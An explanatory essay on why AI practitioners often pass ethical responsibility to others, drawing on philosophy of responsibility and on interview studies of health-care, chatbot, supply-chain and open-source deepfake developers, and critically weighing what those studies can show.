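# Why AI practitioners often treat ethics as someone else's responsibility, and how computing education reinforces it

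## What it means to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems think of the ethical questions those systems raise as someone else's job. These questions include whether a system treats some groups worse than others, whether it exposes private information, and who could get hurt when it fails. An engineer may think these questions are important and still expect a product manager, an ethics team, the customer or a legislature to deal with them. But if everyone expects someone else to deal with them, possibly nobody will.

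An AI practitioner here is anyone who researches, builds or ships AI systems for a living, and several kinds of practitioner usually work on a commercial product. Machine-learning engineers prepare data and train the model, the part of the system that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label or a score. Specialists in human-computer interaction (HCI) study how people use computer systems and how those systems affect them. Product managers lead the product team, which turns the model into something customers can use. Some companies also have an ethics team, which is assigned the work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability that the industry calls responsible AI. With the work divided this way, an engineer could easily assume that an ethical question belongs to another department, as some makers of chatbots and robots did when they said that they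 were not HCI people.

### One engineer, four kinds of responsibility

"That's not my responsibility" can be true in one sense of "responsibility" and false in another. Suppose an engineer at a software firm says it about a CV-screening model she trained on an employer's past hiring decisions. The employer seldom hired people with gaps in their work history, so the model gives such people low scores. After the employer installs it, hundreds of well-qualified applicants who took time off to raise children or recover from an illness never get an interview.

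Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, divide questions like this one by senses of responsibility, based on those of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Boxer (2014), in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, lists Hart's four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity. Porter and colleagues assume that adults at work have capacity (the ability to understand and control what one does), and replace that sense with moral responsibility.

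The engineer is *causally responsible* for the rejections if she was a cause of them, even a minor one. She was a cause if her action was a necessary element of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Her choice of training data meets this test, as do the employer's hiring history and the decision of whoever set the cut-off score. Being a cause does not by itself make anyone blameworthy.

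Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. If the engineer was told to reach a certain accuracy by March, checking who gets rejected was not one of her tasks. But Porter and colleagues also recognise a general moral duty not to harm people without justification, and a manager can hardly remove that duty by leaving it out of a job description. They add that a well-assigned role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A deadline that leaves no time to test for unfair rejections does not meet the last criterion.

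It is reasonable to ask the engineer for her reasons if she was a cause of the rejections, could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen roughly what would happen. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. Whether anyone can make her explain herself is a separate matter. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can demand explanations and perhaps impose sanctions. The engineer has to answer to her manager for the March deadline, but rejected applicants cannot make her explain the rejections.

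Being responsible can mean being legally liable. In common-law countries, a negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, causing harm of a kind the duty covers. Courts can also make an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit, so the engineer's firm might owe money for her mistake. A rejected applicant would probably do better under discrimination law. The model can't be liable, since no legal system treats AI systems as persons.

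Porter and colleagues stress that causing harm is necessary but not sufficient for blame, and that the same is true of having had a duty. So the engineer may be right that fairness testing was not her task and that no court would hold her liable, and still have something to answer for.

### Five statements that sound alike

People who pass ethics on to others give different reasons for it, and the reasons call for different remedies. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) shows some of this variety in its analysis of interviews with 40 people in the United States who develop machine-learning tools for health care. One developer, who had worked only on software that supports clinical decisions, did not see "a huge amount of risk" there. Another wondered what safeguards could keep patients' genetic data away from insurance underwriters. A third said with resignation that "a company's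 gonna do what a company's gonna do". And one explained a gap in their work by saying "I'm not like a health economist type of person".

Nichol and colleagues labeled that last remark "Not my job", which they defined as lacking the expertise or the work not being one's role. Those are different claims. A course in health economics would address the lack of expertise, but it might not make the work part of someone's role.

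The way to tell such statements apart is to ask what would have to change before the person took the question up.

| Statement | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Ethics is irrelevant to my work | The person can name no way the system could hurt anyone, and reconsiders on seeing harm from a similar system |
| I lack the skill | The person tries and does it badly, or starts doing it after training |
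| I lack the information | The person starts once somebody explains who uses the system and what happens to them |
| I lack the power | The person raised a concern and somebody overruled it, or acts once they have the authority |
| It is not my role | The person has the skill, the information and the authority, and still passes the question on until it enters their job description |

An outside researcher can rarely run that experiment inside a company. The best alternatives are to examine records of what people did when a problem came up, compare people with the same job but different training, and ask practitioners directly whether they would check if they had the data tomorrow. The reasons also reinforce one another. Someone who thinks fairness is another team's job has little reason to learn how to measure it, and after a few years will truly lack the skill.

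The five also differ in how well they work as excuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal link to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has worked out how far people in organisations can plead that one of these is missing. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argues that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and that a person need not have foreseen the exact mistake so long as mistakes of that kind were probable. The CV engineer may never have thought about career gaps, but she probably should have known that old hiring decisions reflect old preferences.

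Thompson reads "I had no choice" as usually meaning that someone else set the options. The engineer perhaps could not stop the sale, but she could have written a warning. Another excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson points out that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then no one is responsible.

"It is not my role" differs from these other excuses because the speaker can say it while admitting that she helped cause the harm, knew about it and was free to act. It can still be a good reason, and in a well-run organisation it often will be, but only if somebody else really holds the duty and has the means to carry it out. Whether somebody does is a fact about the company, however sincerely the speaker believes it.

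### The problem of many hands

Even with these distinctions, it can be very hard to identify who is responsible. Thompson (1980) described this difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought the usual responses, which appeal to hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging each official by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

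In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she found it. First, no single person makes all the decisions in a company that produces software. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often building on code written by outsiders. Third, programs depend on other programs. Fourth, when a system includes a machine, the fault may lie in the hardware, the code or the interface between the two.

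The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s that massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports among the causes. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The researchers who reconstructed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others.

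Machine learning divides the work among more people. One group decides what the model should predict, others choose the data, train the model and pick the "best" version, and another group monitors it in use. Many engineers also start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, so their work depends on the many people who built that model. Building from parts without needing to know how they work inside, known as modularity, is ordinary good practice in software. If the CV engineer started from such a model, and its maker was vague about what it was fit for, some of the blame may lie with the maker. Cooper and colleagues add that errors in machine learning are easy to pass off as inevitable. A developer who promised 94 per cent accuracy can say that any particular wrong answer was one of the expected six in a hundred.

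None of this clears individuals of responsibility. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that individual responsibility is easier to identify when a failure is described more narrowly. Perhaps no one person caused the environmental harm of a huge oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, it isn't obvious who caused "unfair hiring", but only a few people could be responsible for not comparing rejection rates before release. Thompson grants that the total harm can still exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for. Thompson proposes appointing specific people to oversee how the organisation works and holding them accountable for that oversight. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge tends to come from colleagues. An ethics team looks like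 an attempt at this remedy, but it also lets everyone else hand off ethical questions.

### Moral disengagement

While the problem of many hands arises from how people arrange work, the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes what happens in a person's mind. Bandura (2002) argues in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that people mostly keep to their own moral standards because they would condemn themselves otherwise. But this self-condemnation has to be activated, and people can prevent that by presenting their conduct as worthy, obscuring their own part in it, playing down the harm, or blaming and dehumanising the victims.

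Obscuring one's own part matters most here, and it takes two forms. People displace responsibility when they see their actions as following an authority's orders, and they diffuse it when they spread it over a group. Division of labour diffuses responsibility because each subdivided task seems harmless, and attention moves from the meaning of the work to its details. The CV engineer might be ashamed to throw a mother's application in the bin by hand, but she feels no such shame when she spends a fortnight raising the model's accuracy by one percentage point. She may also be very conscientious. Bandura thinks a person can have a strong sense of duty to their superiors and no sense of accountability for the effects of their actions.

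It is uncertain how well this carries over to software, because much of Bandura's evidence comes from settings unlike a product team. Many of his examples are atrocities, or laboratory studies in which an experimenter told people to hurt someone. For *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996), Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues built a 32-item questionnaire to measure disengagement and gave it to 799 schoolchildren near Rome, aged 10 to 15. Those who disengaged more also tended to be more aggressive and delinquent.

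The theory also applies only if there is a harm and the person has a moral standard against causing it. An engineer who says that fairness is another team's job may be silencing her conscience or correctly describing how her organisation divides the work, and the remark alone is not enough to tell which. Nichol and colleagues sorted developers' distancing remarks into eight types, four that played down the risk and four that played down the speaker's responsibility, but expressly did not claim that Bandura's mechanism was at work. They also found almost no overlap between the developers who made such remarks and those who accepted some responsibility, but could not say what distinguished the two groups.

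### What interviews, surveys and syllabus counts can establish

Interviews can show which reasons people give and how they word them, but they are a poor way to find out how common a reason is. The reason someone gives an interviewer also may not be the one that moved them at the time. Nichol and colleagues contacted 76 developers, of whom 40 took part. The interviewers never asked directly who should prevent harm, so the developers' remarks about it are less likely to have been prompted by the question, but those who said nothing on the subject may have held any view.

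A survey can measure an attitude, at least among the people who answer, but respondents can easily agree that ethics matters without acting on it. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, tried to address this by comparing the stated concerns of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States with the companies they had applied to. The researchers warn that people who complete surveys without a reward are often more socially engaged than others, and that their sample is too small to represent computing students in general.

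Syllabus counts avoid self-report, but they record only what instructors wrote down. A lecturer may discuss bias for an hour without listing it, or list it for the final week and run out of time. If students from programmes with little ethics turn out to care less about it, the programmes may have taught them that, or students who cared less may have chosen those programmes. Even a perfect count can't separate these explanations. To do that, a researcher would have to follow similar students before and after a course, or find a case where something close to chance decided who got the ethics lesson. The researcher would also need a good measure of the teaching's effect, and Abdalla and colleagues note that most evaluations of ethics teaching rely on proxies such as students' own reports of their satisfaction and awareness.

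## Makers of chatbots and robots who said they were not HCI people

Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who research, design or engineer human-like AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and robots that imitate how people talk or behave. One of them said his team were machine-learning people, not HCI people.

The study focused less on responsibility for ethics than on what the makers of these systems count as "human", and whether that idea leaves out neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. People often compare autistic people to robots, so a designer who removes everything "robotic" from a chatbot may be removing habits that many autistic people share.

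### What the researchers asked

Rizvi and colleagues approached professionals at technology companies and universities, and recruited through community groups, social media and their own contacts. Of the 16 who completed the study, seven worked mainly in AI, seven in HCI and two in human-robot interaction. Eleven had doctorates. Each filled in two surveys and gave two interviews of 30 to 45 minutes.

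The first interview was about a recent project. The interviewers asked how the participant had chosen the system's appearance and way of speaking and measured its performance, and what had frustrated its users. They also asked what later researchers and users might conclude from it about how people interact, and whether designers should cater for people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The second interview covered diversity and disability, partly through workplace scenarios. In one, a new colleague keeps headphones on while presenting at a conference.

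The published interview guide has no questions about who should deal with ethical problems or about model bias, which is a model's tendency to treat some groups worse than others. Participants who mentioned bias therefore probably did so unprompted, and others' silence about it is only weak evidence of what they thought.

### Who raised bias

Rizvi and colleagues name three HCI-focused participants who raised model bias and three AI-focused participants who did not. They report that the AI-focused participants judged their systems only by standard measures such as precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct.

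This contrast depends heavily on participant 2, who raised bias. The researchers count this person as HCI-focused in the text but list their area as AI in the table of participants. If the text is right, the researchers name three of eight HCI people as raising bias and none of six AI people. If the table is right, they name two of seven HCI people and one of seven AI people. The difference can't tell us much about the two professions, because it nearly disappears when one person is reclassified. The same mismatch appears in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same study.

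Twelve of the 16 participants did not discuss how their work might influence later researchers or users, particularly their ideas about how people ought to communicate. Even by the table's count, only seven participants worked in AI, so at least five of those twelve must have come from HCI or human-robot interaction. What HCI people learn about users did not reliably lead them to this concern. The concern is also fairly unusual, since a developer could think hard about privacy and bias without wondering whether a cheerful chatbot changes people's idea of a normal conversation.

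Some HCI people had their own reasons for not addressing ethical questions. One said that neurodivergent users were "not really my expertise". Another gave privacy a low priority because his users belonged to Generation Z, who he thought cared less about it. Two others had worked to protect privacy, one by disabling intrusive features and the other by trying not to make users feel watched.

### Two wordings and a product team

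The paper's discussion section describes several findings differently from its results section.

| Results section | Discussion section |
|---|---|
| An unnamed participant says "not HCI people"; participant 11 says "We weren't UI people" | Participant 11 says "not HCI people" |
| Participant 4 assigns accessibility to the product team; participant 1 expects it to come with commercialisation | Participants 1 and 4 assign ethical concerns to others, such as the product team |
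| The named AI-focused participants did not raise bias | AI-focused participants mentioned bias less often |
| Twelve participants did not discuss downstream effects | Twelve participants believed there would be none |

"We weren't UI people" may mean only that nobody on the team designed user interfaces, the screens and controls people use to operate a system. "Not HCI people" covers much more, since HCI includes the study of how systems affect their users. Participant 11 may have said both, or the paper may give one remark in two versions. Rizvi and colleagues present the HCI version as an explicit example of AI people's lack of concern about bias, but they don't print the question or the rest of the answer. The remark could be an admission that the team lacked a skill or a claim that the work belonged to someone else.

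The inference from accessibility to ethics matters more. Accessibility means making a system usable by people with disabilities, and shutting them out is an ethical matter. But someone who expects the product team to handle accessibility has not said that the team should also check for bias. Participant 4 had implemented a screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind users, and participant 11 had made his chatbot easier for colour-blind people to use. Both were unsure what neurodivergent users would need, so ignorance seems to explain at least part of what they left out. We also don't know whether participant 4's product team had agreed to do the rest.

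Lastly, someone who does not discuss an effect has not necessarily concluded, rightly or wrongly, that there is none. They may never have thought of it, or may have misunderstood a fairly abstract question.

At least one machine-learning specialist in the study explained a gap in his team's attention to users by the kind of people on the team. Another thought accessibility was the product team's job, and a third expected it to come with commercialisation. The study does not establish that AI specialists disown ethics more often than HCI specialists do.

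### Universities, employers and acquaintances

Rizvi and colleagues suggest that universities encourage such views. Many teach "ethical" or "human-centred" AI in separate departments or programmes from technical AI, and the technical students may then get too little training in recognising ethical problems. They contrast this with structural engineering, where nobody is called an "ethical" structural engineer because safety is part of everyone's job.

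The study did not test this, though it is plausible, and "we are this kind of people, not that kind" sounds like something a person might pick up in a department. The published survey has a question about the level of a participant's highest degree but none about its subject. The second interview included a question about training in building inclusive tools, but the paper does not compare participants with and without such training.

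The participants' own answers point at least as much to their employers. Six of them named their organisation's priorities as a barrier to accessibility. The table of participants lists five of the six under AI and none under HCI, and the five include all three AI participants whom the researchers name as not raising bias. The sixth, who worked on human-robot interaction, said she had to "push" for her ideas at her company and had more freedom in university projects. The AI participants may have differed from the HCI participants in where they worked as well as in what they studied. The researchers asked everyone whether they worked in industry or academia, but the table doesn't include the answers.

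Knowing someone affected seems to have mattered too. Participant 1 doubted that his model's results needed to be accessible, since they were for doctors and biologists, though doctors can also have disabilities. He did see the need for accommodations in his app when he thought of a sibling with impaired vision. After working with a minority community whose tasks were often traumatic, Participant 2 added features meant to avoid distressing people who had been through trauma.

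Rizvi and colleagues also quote a rule from the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers that engineers should work only within their competence. They take it as a reason for computing people to collaborate more with other professions. By that rule, it is acceptable to say "we are not HCI people" if the speaker then finds an HCI specialist to work with.

### Health-care developers who accepted responsibility

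Some of the health-care developers whom Nichol and colleagues interviewed in 2019 and 2020 accepted responsibility. One said that if a model wrongly flagged a patient and the treatment caused distress, the blame would lie at least partly "on our shoulders". Another discussed algorithms that approve or deny insurance claims, where whoever sets the threshold decides which mistakes will be more common. Knowing that colleagues didn't really understand this choice, the developer preferred to err towards paying people. Technical expertise was the reason for taking on the question here, whereas Rizvi's machine-learning specialist used it to explain a gap.

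Few of the developers described doing anything to prevent harm. One had helped steer a separate analytics team away from building models to predict costs, which the developer thought could produce irrelevant or harmful predictions.

Others relied on the clinician or the law. One compared the software to a cartoon dog that turns itself into an arrow, because it points and the doctor then goes to look and decides what to do. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023), a fuller analysis of the same interviews, reports that one developer expected clinicians to understand the details of any algorithm they used. Some developers looked to regulation, although the group as a whole showed little knowledge of the relevant rules.

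Practitioners who cared about the effects of their work could still rely on the law to prevent harm. One developer said they probably wouldn't stay at their company if its products did not benefit patients, but also recalled raising a possible harm with the company and being "sort of okay" with going ahead because federal law was supposed to prevent it.

The health-care interviews provide only weak evidence against Rizvi and colleagues' view that education explains the difference. Fourteen of the 40 developers had advanced degrees in a health-related subject, so they had studied the field in which their software would be used. Yet Nichol and colleagues could not identify any characteristic of the developers or their organisations that was associated with a better grasp of the harms. They warn that the sample may have been too small to reveal one, and a health degree is not training in HCI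 or ethics.

How much control developers have may partly explain how responsible they feel. Developers interviewed for *The Ethics of Electronic Tracking Devices in Dementia Care* tended to feel more responsible for harms they could anticipate and design against than for how people used their products or for company decisions they doubted they could influence.

### Leaving it to the user

Developers were leaving responsibility to users well before the current generation of chatbots. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) draws on evidence from six people at five companies operating in Finland. All six said it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but that their AI development practices did not do so. Most could name something their company did to avoid or limit harm, but they thought it was then up to the user to stay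 safe.

One respondent, whose company made software for factories, said that the workers at a paper plant did not know what happened inside the system and did not need to. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that developers expected users to judge the system's suggestions critically but saw little reason to show them how it worked. This is a poor way to hand over responsibility, because a worker who knows only that data goes in and suggestions come out has little chance of noticing a bad suggestion.

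Vakkuri and colleagues also conclude that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues, but they support this by quoting a respondent who worked on medical software and said the team thought about ethics even less because the rules were already so clear. The rules may well have protected patients, but they also gave developers a reason to stop thinking about whatever the rules left out.

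In a second Finnish study, researchers interviewed eight people about three health-care projects. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) reported the first results, and *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) covered the same interviews at greater length. The later title comes from a developer's reason for not worrying about ethics, although the teams were testing their prototypes with real customers. One project was a tool that could affect the diagnosis of memory illnesses, using a test that people could take unsupervised. Its developers thought it was enough to stress that the tool only advised doctors.

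Another developer said "We developers are all responsible", but did not see what responsibility had to do with product development. Some of this confusion may come from language. The interviews were in Finnish, and Vakkuri and colleagues warn that "responsibility" and "accountability" do not translate neatly. Both studies are small and too old to describe companies today. The second is still useful for its observation that the developers could think of ways their systems might hurt people, but seemed to do so only once an interviewer asked.

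### When developers imagine being the patient

A more recent experiment shows how much the question can matter. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) put 20 developers of health-care machine learning into five groups of four and gave them three design tasks about people at risk of diabetes. The first was to plan a research project, and the second was to design a tool for a health system. The third was the same as the second, except that the developers had to imagine that the health system also provided their own medical care. In each task they wrote their ideas on virtual sticky notes, which the researchers sorted by subject.

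Social and ethical issues appeared in 3.3 per cent of the notes for the first task, 7.2 per cent for the second and 29.1 per cent for the third. The number of such notes rose from 10 in the second task to 23 in the third, even though the developers wrote fewer notes overall. They also wrote far more about the people involved, especially patients. One developer objected that being a patient would be a conflict of interest and might bias the model.

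An obvious weakness of the experiment is that every group did the tasks in the same order, so some developers may have turned to ethics in the third task because they had run out of technical ideas. The new instruction was also close to a request to think about patients. But the developers did not need an ethics course to raise these concerns. The AI specialists who never mentioned bias to Rizvi and colleagues might have had a lot to say about it if someone had asked them to imagine being misunderstood by their chatbot.

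## Engineers who build components for other people's AI products

The health-care developers who imagined being patients at least knew that their software was for patients. Many engineers who write training tools, assemble datasets or release models know much less about the people their work will affect, because other companies put that work into products the engineers may never hear of.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people with AI expertise about how far they felt responsible for the harm their systems might do. They came from eight companies, the largest with more than 100,000 workers, three universities and six open-source projects. They increasingly had to answer questions from responsible AI guidelines about who their systems might hurt, but often regarded these questions as beyond their agency, capability or responsibility.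 They did not deny that AI could hurt people, but nearly always thought that preventing it was a job for someone outside their own team.

Widder and Nafus don't count how many participants held each view. They put much of this attitude down to modularity.

### Why software comes in modules

Programmers have divided large systems into self-contained modules since the 1970s, because no one can understand a whole operating system at once. Each module has an interface, which specifies what the module accepts and what it returns. A face-detection module might accept a photograph and return the position of each face in it. A programmer writing a camera app needs to know only the detector's interface. Different teams can then write the app and the detector, and the detector's team can rewrite its internal code without breaking the app. Widder and Nafus note that the evidence for the benefits of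 modularity is mixed. Modular programs may need fewer repairs, but a system with too many small modules can fail where the modules connect.

An interface leaves out whatever the next programmer doesn't need to make the software run. The face detector's interface usually doesn't describe whose photographs its maker trained it on, so the app's programmer may never learn that few of them showed dark-skinned people. The maker also gets no notice that one customer is building a camera and another is building a system to pick people out of a crowd. The programmer and the maker could both find out, but only by doing extra work that nobody has asked for. Widder and Nafus argue that modularity is a way of writing code that also becomes a set of beliefs about what an engineer should attend to. Their participants could see harm when they stepped outside the role of software engineer.

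Not knowing how a module works inside does more damage in machine learning than in ordinary software, where it matters little if the module does what its interface specifies. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary modules to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Once a developer has trained an existing model further on new data, it is hard to tell which parts of its behaviour came from the original model and which from the new data.

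### From a dataset to a doctor's office

Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a large language model, which learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The app's developer then fine-tunes this "pretrained" model, meaning that it trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, here the records of two hospitals. If we add the people who collected the original text, a product team and a clinic that buys the app, the chain might look like this:

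| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset compiler | Where the text came from and what the filters removed | Which text goes in, and what the documentation discloses |
| Maker of the pretrained model | How training went, and the scores on general tests | The model, its terms of use and its documentation |
| Fine-tuner | The medical purpose and the hospitals' records | The added data and the medical tests, but not the original model |
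| Product team | Which clinics bought the app and what they complain about | Screens, warnings and whom to sell to |
| Clinic | Its patients, and the mistakes its doctors catch | How doctors use the summaries, and whether to keep the app |

Suppose the app often leaves out symptoms that patients describe in non-standard English. The dataset compiler may know that such English was scarce in the data, but not that a doctor will rely on the result. The clinic may notice the omissions, but it can't tell whether the original text, the pretraining or the hospital records caused them. The fine-tuner is probably in the best position to catch the problem, since they know what the app is for and can still retrain the model. But they have to think to test for it, and they may assume that the model's maker already has.

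Asking suppliers for more information helps less than one might expect. Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool built from several companies' models, whose developer has to tell applicants which parts of their application counted against them. The developer can thoroughly probe only its own model, so it combines its own approximate explanation with those from its suppliers. Each company can magnify the error in the explanations it receives before adding its own. In a simple chain of *d* models, the expected squared error can grow in proportion to *C*^(*d*−1), where *C* is a constant that depends partly on how rough the approximations are. If *C* were 2, a chain of five models could multiply the original squared error by 16, before counting the errors added along the way. In the researchers' simulations with small neural networks, an applicant who followed the combined explanation would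 have had to change more to reverse the decision than one who got an explanation of the whole system.

A model's good behaviour doesn't reliably survive fine-tuning either. Hopkins and colleagues show that a fine-tuner can undo a fairness constraint that the original maker trained into a model, but that the constraint still limits how well the fine-tuner can combine accuracy with its own fairness criteria. So the fine-tuner may be wrong to assume that the supplier has taken care of fairness, and the supplier can't leave fairness entirely to the fine-tuner because it has already made some of the decisions.

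### The engineers' reasons

The people Widder and Nafus interviewed reasoned differently depending on where they worked in the chain. An academic who had found a general way to optimise models thought its uses were "potentially endless" and couldn't name a misuse specific to it. One participant compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe, which somebody else buys and turns into gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

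Further down the supply chain, an engineer had built a machine translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for those parts, and he expected any engineer who used his demo to already know about bias. He believed the client who deployed the service had final responsibility.

Other reasons had less to do with the chain. One man had no time in his week for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. He needs his manager to give him some time. A student who was building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge the limits of his data. A day with a radiographer might solve that problem. At another company, a user-experience researcher who talked to customers thought he might do the ethics assessments better than the engineers who filled them in, but it was not his role.

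Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because people close to the customer also passed responsibility on. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad to have program managers as a "buffer", which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His firm vetted its customers, but he could have learned more about how they used the software and was instead trying to be less involved. On Thompson's account of excuses, such ignorance is a weak excuse because it is partly deliberate.

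When engineers did look at a client's data, it could change what they did. One engineer watched the video a prospective client had supplied for an "object tracking" project. It showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept postponing the project until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who inspected the data.

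We can't tell from the interviews how much of the effect comes from modularity and how much from commercial pressure. One participant said that his company was too focused on growth for ethical AI to be a big concern, and another feared that raising ethics with every customer would drive them away. Widder and Nafus accept that profit matters, and treat modularity as shaping how engineers see such pressures. That is plausible, but even a company that documented its components perfectly could prefer not to ask what its customers were doing with them.

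### Located accountability

For an alternative, Widder and Nafus turn to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for twenty years inside a multinational company. In *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002), Suchman criticises "design from nowhere", in which designers treat a technology as a finished object that a company can ship to anyone, and forget their own place among the people who make and use it. She also criticises "detached intimacy", in which designers are deeply involved with their own laboratory and employer but cut off from outsiders who might challenge them, and end up leaving responsibility to the employer.

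Under Suchman's proposal, *located accountability*, people answer for what they can see and do from where they stand. Everyone sees only part of a system, but she argues that this relieves no one of responsibility. She also argues that designers should give up the illusion that they control a technology and keep asking how to proceed responsibly.

Her example is a large law firm, where her team was designing software for the staff who catalogued documents for court cases. Suchman's team watched the staff and saw that the work, which the lawyers considered mindless, took a good deal of judgement. Then the firm's technology director told the team, in confidence, that managers might send the work to the Philippines. The designers couldn't stop that, but they could describe accurately what the staff did. They checked their account with the staff's supervisor and presented it to the director.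 Suchman did not expect the presentation alone to change the managers' minds.

The idea suits component makers because it doesn't require them to foresee every use or control their customers. Its weakness is that it sets no standard for how much is enough, so an engineer could mention a flaw to one colleague and claim to have done what she could in her position.

Widder and Nafus sketch three ways to apply it. The most modest keeps work modular: each company would add what it knows to a model card (a short document on a model's data, performance and limits), and managers would decide which parts engineers, salespeople and lawyers fill in. This would be easy to introduce, but harms that don't fit into anyone's section would still be missed. Some companies in the study already left model cards to contractors because engineers considered them paperwork.

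A more demanding approach is to strengthen the connections between companies. Customers would ask their suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it got a fair wage, as buyers of physical goods often do. Contracts could back this up. Suppliers could also make misuse harder. One participant's team had removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?), although a determined customer could still build the missing parts.

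The most radical approach is to reject modularity and build software with the people who will use it. Widder and Nafus cite a team that met community health workers in North Carolina every week for 19 months, and then every two weeks for another six months, to create a patient intake form. Software built this way probably fits its users well. But it is hard to see how anyone could write a compiler or a general image model like this, and Widder and Nafus admit that the approach raises difficult questions about such tools. They did not test any of the three approaches. Stronger connections seem the most promising for ordinary component makers, since they supply the missing knowledge without requiring companies to stop selling components.

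### Deepfake software and "Freedom 0"

Open-source developers have even less contact with their users, who can download the code without telling anyone. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven members of a project that makes deepfake software, which replaces one person's face in a video with another's. The project's leaders publicly opposed using the software on people without their consent. But they had chosen a licence based on "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may use a program for any purpose, and then cited it as a reason they could not prevent misuse.

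Some members said that others would develop the technology anyway, or that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. Many thought a filter against pornography was pointless because anyone could delete it from the code. One leader feared a filter would do harm by driving users to a copy of the software without the project's rules. But another participant pointed out that most people who wanted pornographic deepfakes had little interest in how the software worked, so even a removable filter would stop a lot of them.

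The leaders did control their own labour. They refused to help anyone make pornographic deepfakes and banned people who asked. Yet one leader sometimes came across pornographic uses in users' crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because he was using the reports to improve the software. He knew about particular cases of misuse and had decided that they were not important to his work.

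Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how developers build a system from harms that come from how people use it. Open code helps with the first kind, since anyone can inspect it for faults or hidden programs, such as the cryptocurrency miner somebody put into a closed-source deepfake app. It doesn't help when the software works perfectly and the user's purpose is the problem, and improving the software may then make the harm worse.

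### Which uses can a component maker foresee?

Component makers can argue that they can't foresee everything their customers will do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives reasons to take this defence seriously. The developer of a model for one task knows its final use and often works with the customer, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee many of its uses. Even when the general area of use is predictable, the particular outcome may not be. The law is also generally reluctant to hold makers of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harm if the systems have substantial lawful uses. Without that reluctance, a company that made a spreadsheet program might be liable for any fraud committed with it.

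But an engineer who can't list every use of a component may still know some of them. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, in which 96 per cent of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent. This was already the main use of the technology, so the members of the deepfake project did not have to predict it.

The makers of much more general image models have had similar evidence for some time. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to produce pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96 per cent were for pictures of women, and many showed signs of a sexual purpose, which the hosting sites' rules forbade. Making a variant can take as few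 as 20 images and 15 minutes. The maker of an image model can't know which woman somebody will target next, but under Thompson's test, harm of that kind need only have been probable.

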